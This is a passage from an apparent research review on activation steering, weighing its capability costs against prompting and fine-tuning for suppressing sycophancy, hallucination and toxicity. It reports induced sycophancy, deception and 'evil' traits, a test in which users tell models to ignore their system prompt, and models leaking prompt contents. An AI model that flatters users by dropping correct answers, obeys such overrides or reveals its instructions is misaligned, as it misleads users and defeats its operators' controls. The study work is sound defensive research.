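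Rotation also increases the stream's component in the direction perpendicular to sycophancy, from 1.4 units to 5 in the example. If that direction represents something else, the method has amplified it.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is the difference in means for the behaviour, and the other, b₂, captures how this direction varies between layers. If r is the length of the part of h inside the plane, the rule is

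h becomes (part of h outside the plane) + r(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Vu and Nguyen tested refusal in six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, rotating activations to angles 10° apart around a full circle. Models with 7 billion parameters or more wrote coherent text at every angle. The two 3B models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles, and Llama 3.2 3B sometimes refused in other languages. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that point towards refusal, kept perplexity much closer to normal. Even so, Qwen2.5 3B lost accuracy on all the benchmarks between 160° and 280°, which Vu and Nguyen attribute to another feature in the same plane. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the study could have missed losses of several points in the other models.

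This formula preserves an activation's length, because it leaves the part outside the plane unchanged and keeps the length r of the part inside. Dang and Ngo (2026) are therefore mistaken when they argue in *Selective Steering* that the formula causes trouble by failing to preserve length. It does erase the activation's original angle, since every token ends up at the same θ. Their own method rotates each activation by a fixed amount, which keeps the differences between tokens. It also steers only layers where examples with and without the behaviour fall on opposite sides of zero along the direction.

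In tests on eight models, the method never pushed perplexity above the preset limit, while Angular Steering often did in the smaller models. The method also had almost no reported loss on benchmarks of 100 questions each. Since both methods preserve the length of the activation vectors, the improvement must come from the different rotation, the choice of layers, or both.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that strongly rotating activations while keeping their length fixed can greatly raise perplexity and damage capabilities. Letting the activations grow modestly lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. Length therefore seems to be another setting to tune.

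### How: leaving harmless inputs unchanged

*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the input. It learns a matrix Δ and adds Δh to the activation h. This added vector should be close to zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal direction for harmful ones. A matrix's null space is the set of inputs it maps to zero, so the condition on harmless requests is called a null-space constraint.

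Suppose all the harmless requests in the training sample have activations like (3, 0) and (5, 0). A matrix that ignores the first number and multiplies the refusal direction by the second leaves them unchanged. It adds 3 units of refusal to a harmful request at (4, 3). But it also adds 1 unit to an unusual harmless request at (4, 1), because the sample included nothing like it. How well the matrix protects harmless requests therefore depends on how well the sample covers them.

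*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compares AlphaSteer with a simpler method that computes one number per token to set the steering strength. The simpler method had a better trade-off between steering and MMLU accuracy in all three models tested. AlphaSteer's losses were largest in Qwen2.5 7B, so its constraint did not eliminate them in practice. The simpler method's developers ran the comparison and had to set up AlphaSteer themselves, and a better setup might narrow the gap.

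### How much of the cost was avoidable?

Herbster and colleagues' MASK result is the strongest evidence here of avoidable performance loss, because it compares two methods on the same model at nearly the same level of honesty. StMP still lost 3 MMLU points, but that is only an upper limit on how much this level of honesty has to reduce Llama 3.3 70B's score. A better method might lose fewer points, though the experiment gives no reason to assume it would lose none.

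Gated methods can also make the remaining damage to a model's capabilities look smaller than it is. If a gate stays shut on MMLU questions, the score won't change, however much damage the steering does when the gate opens. Researchers could measure that damage by forcing the gate open during the capability tests, or by putting the test questions into conversations that trigger it. The result would matter most to users who trigger the gate by accident, such as a doctor correcting a patient's record.

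We also can't add up the reductions in damage from different choices. If a gate already prevents all the damage on harmless requests, a cleaner direction can't reduce it further, though it may still improve the replies that the gate lets the method change. Izawa and colleagues do not establish how much combining their choice of heads with rotation or gating would help. Tripathi and colleagues combined selected heads with a gate but didn't test either one alone.

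## Do prompting and fine-tuning suppress the same failures more cheaply?

Prompting usually gets a model to adopt a topic or personality with less damage to its writing than steering does. Results for suppression are mixed. Steering was better at removing toxic text, instructions were better at keeping models off unwanted topics, and each had a different advantage against sycophancy.

### Why a cheaper alternative matters

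Prompt instructions and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on good examples, can also make a failure rarer. If either one suppresses the failure as much as steering does but with fewer drawbacks, then steering's extra drawbacks aren't an unavoidable part of suppressing that failure.

Prompting gives the stronger form of this argument because it leaves the model's weights alone. A prompt works by changing the activations at later tokens, so *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) treats prompting as a kind of activation steering that the model carries out itself. If a prompt suppresses a failure with little loss of performance elsewhere, then some set of changes to the activations does too, even if nobody has found a vector that produces them. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could show only that a slightly different model avoids the failure with so little loss.

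Neither result would prove that turning down a particular component does little harm to a model's other abilities. An instruction might make a model output "I don't know" while its H-Neurons stay as active as before. If those neurons also help with grammar, suppressing them would still damage the model's grammar.

### Adding a topic

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could make Gemma 2 2B and 9B work a given topic into replies to unrelated requests, using 500 topics per steered layer. A judge gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the topic, the reply's relevance to the request, and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0.

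Prompting scored 0.89 on average, three kinds of fine-tuning scored 0.62 to 0.74, steering with a difference-in-means vector scored 0.24, and steering with a sparse autoencoder feature scored 0.17. Stronger steering always made replies less relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later found in *Steering LLMs?* that steering with better-chosen features scored almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, but still below prompting. They note that the comparison may be unfair to steering, since the model's developers had already trained it to follow instructions.

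Macocco and colleagues ran a similar test with 60 topics, such as carrots, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. A base model has only learned to continue text. They compared simple prompts and LoRA fine-tuning with three steering methods: Li, Patel and colleagues' method, a difference-in-means vector, and a learned map that moves activations towards those typical of the topic. In the base models, when steering added the topic, it greatly reduced fluency and relevance. Prompting and fine-tuning added the topic more reliably and produced more fluent text.

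In Macocco and colleagues' experiment, steering hardly added the topic to the instruction-tuned models' text, which stayed fluent. This isn't true of all instruction-tuned models, because some vectors worked moderately well on the ones in AxBench. The steering may have been too weak for the models Macocco and colleagues tested.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, measured how steering a model toward a topic affects its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests. They compared prompting with two kinds of trained vector, one that acts on every token and another that acts on only four tokens of the prompt. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 32B on shortened versions of the tests, averaged over 50 topics.

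| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | Overall steering score on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.0% | 97.0% | |
| Prompt | 63.8% | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Vector, every token | 41.1% | 6.6% | 0.75 |
| Vector, four prompt tokens | 58.4% | 78.2% | 1.04 |

The accuracies ranked in the same order in both Gemma 2 models. Even the prompt lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 10 points, which Bao and colleagues see as a sign of an inherent tension between adding a topic and answering test questions. But most of the vector's 90-point loss on GSM8K came from the steering method, since limiting the vector to four tokens recovered about 72 points. The overall steering score combines the topic's presence with relevance and fluency, so the methods weren't quite compared at equal effect.

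### Eliciting a trait

The largest reported gap in coherence between prompting and steering comes from *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?* They induced 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, sycophancy, and speaking like a pirate or Marie Curie. They used either a prompt beginning "You are" or steering with a difference-in-means vector in layer 15. Mean coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Mean relevance was 44.0 with steering, 78.6 with prompting in Llama, and 82.4 with prompting in a GPT-4 model.

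We can learn little from these averages about how much suppression degrades a model's output. They cover all trials, apparently including some at steering strengths so high that coherence approached zero, and someone using the method would choose a lower strength. The judge's rubric for relevance also penalises hallucinations, so successfully making a model hallucinate should lower its relevance score. Bas and Novak were also adding traits, and Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying a trait damages coherence sooner than suppressing it does.

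The gap between steering and prompting also depended on the type of behaviour. For misaligned behaviours such as sycophancy and deception, the two methods produced similar trait scores in Llama (71.3 for steering and 69.4 for prompting). For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can shift a model's disposition but can't supply the facts of someone's life.

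Heyman and Vandeputte made a fairer comparison by matching coherence. They found that prompting changes activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a method that sets a separate strength for each token:

h becomes h + α × max(0, h·w + b) × v

Here v is the steering direction, and w and b are learned values that determine where to apply it. If h·w + b is negative at a token, the method does not steer that token. Training makes the steered activations as similar as possible to those a successful prompt produces. The table gives average scores for three induced traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) when each method's coherence equals that of prompting.

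| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vector, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength set per token, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The simple vector, the kind Bas and Novak used, did far worse than prompting, but the best trained methods matched or beat prompting. Much of steering's disadvantage at eliciting traits therefore comes from how researchers build and apply the vector.

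### Removing toxic text

Macocco and colleagues found the opposite ranking for removal. On requests designed to draw out toxic replies, all three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a large margin. They built the steering interventions from 356 highly toxic texts and 379 harmless ones, and fine-tuned the models on 455 toxic openings with harmless continuations. The prompts gave general advice, such as to be positive and always nice. Macocco and colleagues conclude that prompting has an advantage only in adding concepts.

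But this result covers only how much toxicity each method removed. The fluency scores come from the experiments on adding topics, and the judge model's safety training often stopped it from rating how well toxic replies followed the request. So we don't know whether steering, which removed more toxicity, also damaged the text more.

Some of that success could come from damage that made the model's replies incoherent. The judge was instructed to rate toxicity without regard to coherence, so a model that repeated a harmless phrase forever would get a perfect score. When Ding and colleagues amplified a refusal feature, broken text accounted for most of the apparent benefit. The same may not have happened here, but only fluency scores for the detoxified replies could rule it out.

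### Avoiding a topic

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with AxBench, tested removal with a score that does count damage to the response. The team rewrote ordinary requests to draw out a particular topic, then tried two ways of suppressing it. One was a system prompt, written by GPT-4o mini for that topic, telling the model to avoid it. The other was a vector trained to add the topic, applied in reverse. The suppression score is the harmonic mean of the topic's absence and the response's relevance and fluency, again from 0 to 2.

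Prompting scored higher in all six combinations of model and layer, by 0.19 to 0.57 points, so its advantage isn't limited to adding concepts, as Macocco and colleagues suggest. But Wu and colleagues report only the combined score for this test, so we can't tell whether the vectors left more of the topic in the text or damaged the text more.

In a second test, the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. This test replaced the topics with 20 rules like those in IFEval, so its scores can't be compared with those from the first test.

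| Test and defence | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary requests: prompt | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Ordinary requests: best vector | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| User overrides: prompt before the request | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| User overrides: prompt after the request | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| User overrides: best vector | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Prompting did worse in the larger model, probably because a model that is better at following instructions is also more likely to obey an instruction to ignore earlier ones. The vector did much better. It also outperformed a system prompt placed before the request when the attack consisted of many examples of the forbidden behaviour. A prompt placed after the request worked about as well as the vector against that attack, but the model tended to reveal the prompt's contents to the user.

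This may explain why prompting did badly against toxicity. Macocco and colleagues used test requests that strongly encouraged toxic text, and their general instruction to be nice was probably less effective than one written for the specific problem would have been. They acknowledge that more sophisticated prompts might have done better.

### Holding on to a right answer

Genadi and colleagues made the most direct comparison on sycophancy by also testing a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful. The table shows their percentages as numbers of right answers, assuming the same 164 test questions as before.

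| Method | Gemma 3 4B, first answer | Gemma 3 4B, after the user objects | Llama 3.2 3B, first answer | Llama 3.2 3B, after the user objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86 | 70 | 85 | 61 |
| Prompt | 103 | 79 | 96 | 79 |
| Steered heads | 90 | 88 | 84 | 81 |

With the prompt, Gemma got 17 more first answers right and Llama got 11 more, while steering the heads hardly changed either model's first answers. After the user objected, the steered models had more right answers than the prompted ones, by nine questions in Gemma and two in Llama, but differences this small could be due to chance.

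The prompt did less than steering to protect right answers from the user's objection. Gemma had 24 fewer right answers after the objection with the prompt, 16 fewer with no intervention, and two fewer with steered heads. These net losses don't measure the sycophancy rate exactly, because Gemma also corrected some wrong answers. But they suggest that the prompt mainly made Gemma more accurate before the objection. An instruction to keep an answer unless the user gives a reason to change it would better test whether prompting can suppress sycophancy.

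### Side effects of further training

A user can't remove fine-tuning by telling the model to ignore it, but fine-tuning has side effects too. Their size depends on the training examples and on which parts of the model researchers train, as Ma et al. and Wei Chen et al. found with sycophancy.

Training on examples can also change a model's style. After Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B on sentences about carrots, it opened a myth with "A long, dark night saw a lone carrot thrive". The sentence is fluent, but a developer who wanted to change only the topic might not want the ornate prose. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety. Tang and colleagues found that refusal weakened after training on hallucination data, although that data was meant to teach a bad trait.

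### Switching an intervention off

Developers can adjust a steering vector's strength for each request or switch it off, which is an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. It is less of an advantage over prompting, since a developer can delete an instruction just as easily. LoRA offers some of the same flexibility. Wu, Yu and colleagues scaled their LoRA matrices by an adjustable factor, although swapping between several sets while the model runs takes extra computing time.

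A vector may also keep working after the model changes. Herbster and colleagues found that an honesty direction taken from a trusted version of a model remained usable in later fine-tuned versions. But *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering permanently into the weights and found that routine fine-tuning could undo much of the change in behaviour, even though it reversed less than 1% of the edit itself. One of the two behaviours tested was the suppression of refusal, and refusal may return especially easily because the model had already learned it. Developers would still need to retest a steered model after each round of training.

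Steering and prompting can also work together. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions, Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with a prompt alone and 93.1% with added steering in one layer, while coherence stayed at about 95. In Phi-3 Mini, the same combination raised the rate from 72.5% to 89.8% and lowered coherence from 84.6 to 82.2. If an instruction can also prevent most sycophancy or hallucination, much weaker steering might be enough to prevent the rest.

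## Is there a cost that no intervention can avoid?

Some loss is unavoidable when a model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, because withholding the wrong ones means withholding some right ones too. It is less clear whether the way models are built forces any further loss. Neurons linked to a failure often have useful functions as well, but an intervention that accounts for these functions, or acts only on some inputs, may preserve them.

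A loss can have three sources. The behaviour itself may involve a trade-off, so that no system with the same information could reduce the failure without giving something up. A particular model may use the same parts for the failure and for a useful ability, though another model might not. Or the intervention may be crude, and a better one on the same model would avoid the loss.

### Why guessing pays

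The case for an unavoidable loss is clearest for hallucination, and it doesn't depend on findings about neurons. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because both training and tests reward guessing.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that recur constantly, so the model can learn them, but no pattern links people's names to their birthdays. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that, with high probability,

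hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once in training − δ − small corrections

Here δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. A model with δ = 0 will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text has no errors. Reducing that to 5% requires a δ of at least about 0.15. The bound covers any procedure that starts from the same text, so it should also cover suppressing neurons, unless the intervention adds new facts. Suppressing this kind of hallucination therefore provably makes the model fit its training text less closely than it could.

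Most users wouldn't mind this cost. Someone who asks for an unlisted birthday would rather get "I don't know" than a date that merely looks right. So a small rise in perplexity after an intervention may not be damage that anyone needs to avoid.

Most tests reward guessing because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this right-or-wrong marking.

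A model that often declines to answer can get almost as many questions right as one that rarely does. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article announcing the research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5 Thinking Mini declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. Since these are different models, the figures don't show how many correct answers either would lose if it were made more cautious.

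The 2026 paper measures that loss in four models that were among the best in late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The paper reports accuracy and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so we can calculate the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
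| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Every model lost one correct answer for every two to four errors it avoided. The check doesn't alter the model's activations, so damaged neurons can't explain the loss. A weak check might explain it, because two answers are only a rough guide to whether the first is correct.

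But even a perfect check can't help if the model has no information that distinguishes its right guesses from its wrong ones. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 such questions. If it answers them all, it gets about 30 right and 70 wrong. Avoiding the 70 errors means losing the 30 right answers, whatever method researchers use. If the questions ask for birthdays the model has never seen, it loses only about one right answer for every 364 errors it avoids. The unavoidable loss is therefore larger when the model partly knows the answer than when it knows nothing about it.

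OpenAI is right that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but abstaining may also lose some right answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. When declining earned half as much credit as a right answer, and this was stated in the question, the agreement check raised all four models' scores. The check still withholds some right answers, but this scoring also gives it credit for preventing errors.

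### Neurons that serve two purposes

The second possible source of loss is components that contribute to both failures and useful behavior. Suppose a neuron with activation z and output vector w pushes the residual stream along both a failure direction v and a useful direction u. It adds z(w·v) along v and z(w·u) along u. Scaling z changes both contributions by the same factor, so it can't remove one and keep the other on the same token.

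If the H-Neurons drive over-compliance, as Gao and colleagues argue, they may also support compliance that users want, and any intervention that suppresses them may reduce both. For example, a novelist who asks for the childhood of an imaginary physicist wants the model to make things up.

Gao and colleagues also found that the neurons they selected in chat models still predicted hallucination in the corresponding base models, so this link forms before any training to please users. In a base model, the neurons may have more to do with filling gaps with something plausible, which could also help with fiction and educated guesses. However, the researchers tested only this prediction in base models, so we don't know what the neurons do there.

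Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, provide more direct evidence of shared mechanisms. They trained copies of three models, some to prefer harmless replies and others to prefer helpful ones. The training only rescaled the neurons' activations, leaving each neuron's input and output weights unchanged. They then ranked the neurons by how much their activations had changed.

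The 20,000 neurons that changed most in safety training made up about 3% to 6% of each model's total. Copying their activations into the model from before safety training gave it over 90% of the trained model's safety performance, while copying random neurons had no effect. About 15,000 neurons were among those that changed most in both safety training and helpfulness training. Two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 7B would share only about 1,100. Training for better reasoning changed a noticeably different set of neurons.

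The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpful model to the safe one, and vice versa. The table shows the change in two scores given by other trained models. A lower harm score means safer replies.

| Model | Safe model with helpful activations: harm | Helpfulness | Helpful model with safe activations: harm | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
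| Mistral 7B | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In all three models, helpful activations made replies more helpful and more harmful, and safe activations did the opposite. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training reduces helpfulness because safety and helpfulness require different activation patterns in the same neurons.

The experiment doesn't show that the two goals must conflict, though. Both scores come from prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Refusing such a prompt is safe, but a scoring model may well rate the refusal as unhelpful, so some of the apparent conflict could come from refusal itself. The trade-off also looks much better in one direction. In Mistral, the safe activations lowered the harm score by 11.9 points and helpfulness by only 1.1.

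A neuron also doesn't need the same activation on every input. It could follow the safe pattern on dangerous requests and the helpful pattern on ordinary ones. The shared neurons may help a model choose between the patterns. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of safety neurons at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It predicted whether the reply would be harmful with an average accuracy of 79.4% on test sets it hadn't been trained on. That is too low to choose between the patterns reliably, but it shows that the activations contain some of the necessary information.

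### Removing one direction while protecting another

Even on a single input, a better-chosen change can sometimes remove the failure without touching the useful ability. Let v and u be directions of length 1 for the failure and the ability, and let c = v·u be their cosine. Call the amount of the stream h along a direction its reading, so the failure reading is a = h·v and the useful reading is b = h·u. Projecting out v gives

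h′ = h − av

h′·u = b − ca

The failure reading is now zero, and the useful reading has changed by −ca.

To protect u, we can move the stream along the part of v that is perpendicular to u. This part is v − cu, and its length is √(1 − c²). Dividing by the length gives a direction of length 1:

w = (v − cu)/√(1 − c²)

Moving along w doesn't change the useful reading, because w·u = 0. Each unit of movement changes the failure reading by w·v = √(1 − c²), so removing all of a takes a change of size

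a/√(1 − c²)

For example, let v = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10). Then c = 0.6, the failure reading is 5 and the useful reading is 11. Projecting out v gives (0, 10), which lowers the useful reading by 0.6 × 5 = 3, to 8. The protective change instead subtracts 6.25w, where w = (0.8, −0.6) and the size 6.25 is 5/0.8. This gives (0, 13.75), so the failure reading is again 0, but the useful reading is still 0.8 × 13.75 = 11.

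The protective change is 1.25 times as large as the projection, and the extra size can do damage elsewhere. In the example, the protective change raised the second number from 10 to 13.75, while projection left it unchanged. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) give a theory of such damage in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. For small vectors, they find that the desired behaviour improves in proportion to the vector's length, while the probability of answering unrelated questions correctly falls with the square of the length. By that rule, a change 1.25 times as large would cause about 1.56 times as much damage to unrelated abilities.

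| Cosine c | Useful reading lost by projection | Size of the protective change | Damage elsewhere, relative to projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1a | 1.01a | 1.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.6a | 1.25a | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.9a | 2.29a | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99a | 7.09a | 50 |

Protecting u is probably worthwhile at a cosine of 0.6, but at 0.99 it could easily do more damage than it prevents. The last column is only a guide, because Wolf and colleagues assume that the steering vector affects unrelated answers at random. A vector built to avoid affecting those answers could do less damage, and the square rule doesn't hold for very large vectors.

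The same rule suggests that weak steering is efficient, because halving a vector's length halves the benefit but cuts the damage to a quarter. On this theory, steering that affects unrelated answers always does some damage, but it does very little when the suppression is slight.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, solve a closely related problem. Their method, SPLICE, is an oblique projection that maps the shift in activations associated with an unwanted concept to zero and leaves the shift associated with a useful label unchanged. Among all projections that do both, it changes typical activations the least. One intended use is to remove gender bias while keeping grammatical gender.

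They also show that if researchers retrain a simple linear classifier after the projection, without any penalty on its weights, every projection that erases the same shift leads to the same predictions, because the classifier can adjust to whatever form the remaining information takes. The choice of projection matters in a steered language model because the later layers stay frozen and can't adjust. A careless projection can itself cause damage by making those layers process incorrectly information that is still there.

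### When protection becomes impossible

The protective change fails if v and u are parallel. With several useful directions, it fails whenever v is a weighted sum of them, or in other words when they span v. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular and that v = 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂. Then for every possible stream,

failure reading = 0.6 × (reading along u₁) + 0.8 × (reading along u₂)

If we keep both useful readings fixed, the failure reading can't change either. SPLICE has an equivalent requirement, that the unwanted shift lie outside the span of the shifts it protects.

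The same limit applies to training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that removes the part of each safety update that lies in a subspace linked to general abilities. It proves that the remaining update improves safety fastest among the directions the method allows. But if an update lay entirely in that subspace, the method would remove all of it, and the model would learn nothing about safety from it.

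Superposition makes this problem more serious. The residual stream of Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 numbers per token, so any 3,584 independent directions span the whole space. If the model represents more features than that, any change to the stream alters at least one feature's reading, and in this strict sense every intervention has side effects.

The side effects may be tiny, however. Shifting a feature by a without affecting k random directions in a d-dimensional space takes a change of size about a/√(1 − k/d). In Qwen2.5 7B, where d is 3,584, that size is 1.01a for 100 protected directions, 1.41a for half of the dimensions, and 6.5a for 3,500. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√3,584, or 0.017, so a change of size a would usually shift even an unprotected feature by only about 0.017a.

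This favours interventions that depend on the input. According to the usual account of superposition, a model can represent so many features because only a few are active at once. A question about basketball doesn't need the features for Python syntax, so an intervention on that question could protect a much smaller set. Small shifts in the inactive features may not affect later neurons. But related features often point in similar directions, so the abilities most closely related to a failure are probably the hardest to protect.

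Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into an optimisation problem. They choose the new activation x that reaches a set amount along the target direction while minimising

collateral damage = average of (f·(x − h))² over the other features f

There are too many features to list, so the researchers use the model's activations on ordinary text to estimate the damage. Disturbing a direction does more damage when these activations are often large along it.

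They prove that a plain rotation towards or away from the target feature is the best way to limit the worst possible damage if all the other features are nearly perpendicular to the target. A more elaborate change can help only if the useful features are spread unevenly. In their tests on four models, allowing for this unevenness left average accuracy within 0.4 points of the plain rotation's. In Qwen2.5 14B, their damage measure also had a correlation below −0.9 with benchmark accuracy. But they varied the damage partly by changing the steering strength, so almost any measure that grows with strength would also have correlated strongly with accuracy.

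### What the geometry leaves out

The derivation protects a reading at one layer, but a useful ability depends on what later layers do with the whole stream. Those layers are nonlinear, and a neuron that combines the protected reading with a changed one might respond differently. The ability would then get worse even though its own reading had not changed.

Ong and colleagues found cosine similarity a poor predictor of side effects, and they cite earlier work in which making steering vectors perpendicular didn't eliminate interference. Their own forecast, which uses a map W to a later layer and a probe r there, suggests a better way to choose what to protect. It predicts that a change x to the stream will affect the probe's reading by

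(Wx)·r = x·(Wᵀr)

So x should be perpendicular to Wᵀr, which may not resemble the direction researchers would use to steer the behaviour. But choosing x this way would give partial protection at best, because the map only roughly predicted the side effects of steering.

Ong and colleagues also provide good evidence that steering itself creates many of the links between behaviours. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects, but in ordinary text from the same models, the largest pattern accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0%. The models can evidently vary these behaviours fairly independently, so adding one fixed vector may link behaviours that normally vary separately. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because scores for individual replies contain noise that averaging removes from the side effects.

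However, the side effects in each model had fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling. If every intervention worked through so few patterns, it would be hard to suppress one behaviour while protecting dozens of others. But Ong and colleagues used only difference-in-means vectors. Other vectors, or vectors that change with the input, might be able to change one behaviour without changing the others that shifted with it here.

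### Do larger models have more room?

A wider model has more dimensions, so random directions overlap less and protective changes can be smaller. Larger models may also represent more features, which would use up some of the extra room. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) proposes that abilities appear to conflict because narrow models squeeze more of them into fewer dimensions. In five families of base models, some benchmark scores fell as others rose. Dividing the scores by each model's width made the correlation strongly positive in all five families. In the Pythia models, for example, it went from −0.989 to +0.963.

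Dividing two scores by the same number can create such a correlation by itself. Suppose a model with width 1 scores 0.3 on one test and 0.7 on another, and a model with width 2 scores 0.4 and 0.6. The wider model scores higher on the first test but lower on the second. After dividing by width, its scores are 0.2 and 0.3, both lower than the narrower model's, so the two scores now appear to move together. The change of sign is therefore poor evidence that width removes the trade-off.

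Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much effort it takes to hold a model to a fixed safety target as the model grows. He models the effort as

B = aN^α

where N stands for the model's capability, and a and α are constants fitted for each kind of risk. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for truthfulness, so the effort hardly changed with size. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but Canale counts that result as undetermined. In any case, α describes the effort needed to reach a target, and a method could take little effort and still damage other abilities.

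The larger models Gao and colleagues tested responded less to changes in their H-Neurons than the smaller ones did. This could mean that larger models are more robust, but it also means that scaling down their H-Neurons by the same factor reduces over-compliance less. Without capability scores at equal suppression, we can't tell whether larger models lose less capability.

### How to tell the sources apart

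*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that studies of the "alignment tax" measure several different trade-offs. It concludes that these studies justify measuring safety and usefulness together, rather than assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The same caution applies to suppression, where each possible source of loss needs to be tested separately.

| Source of the loss | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
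| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade-off in the behaviour itself | The loss appears in different models and with every method, including those that leave activations alone, or a proof shows that the available information can't prevent it | Some system with the same information suppresses the failure without the loss |
| Shared machinery in one model | The best interventions on that model all cause the loss, but a retrained or different model avoids it | An intervention on the same model, with its weights unchanged, avoids the loss at equal suppression |
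| Crude intervention | Another intervention on the same model causes a smaller loss at equal suppression | A wide search, including interventions that depend on the input, finds nothing better |

Finding that two behaviours share neurons does not establish the middle claim. Chen and colleagues would also need to show that no change to those neurons, even one that varied with the request, could make the model safer without making it less helpful.

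One experiment could test all three explanations. Suppose researchers halve a model's invented answers in several ways, and zeroing neurons loses 8 right answers per 100 questions, the best gated and protective intervention loses 2, and a retrained copy with the same knowledge loses 0.5. At least 6 of the 8 lost answers would then be due to zeroing. Up to 1.5 more might be due to the original model using the same neurons for different purposes, although a better intervention could reduce that figure. The trade-off in the behaviour itself would account for at most 0.5.
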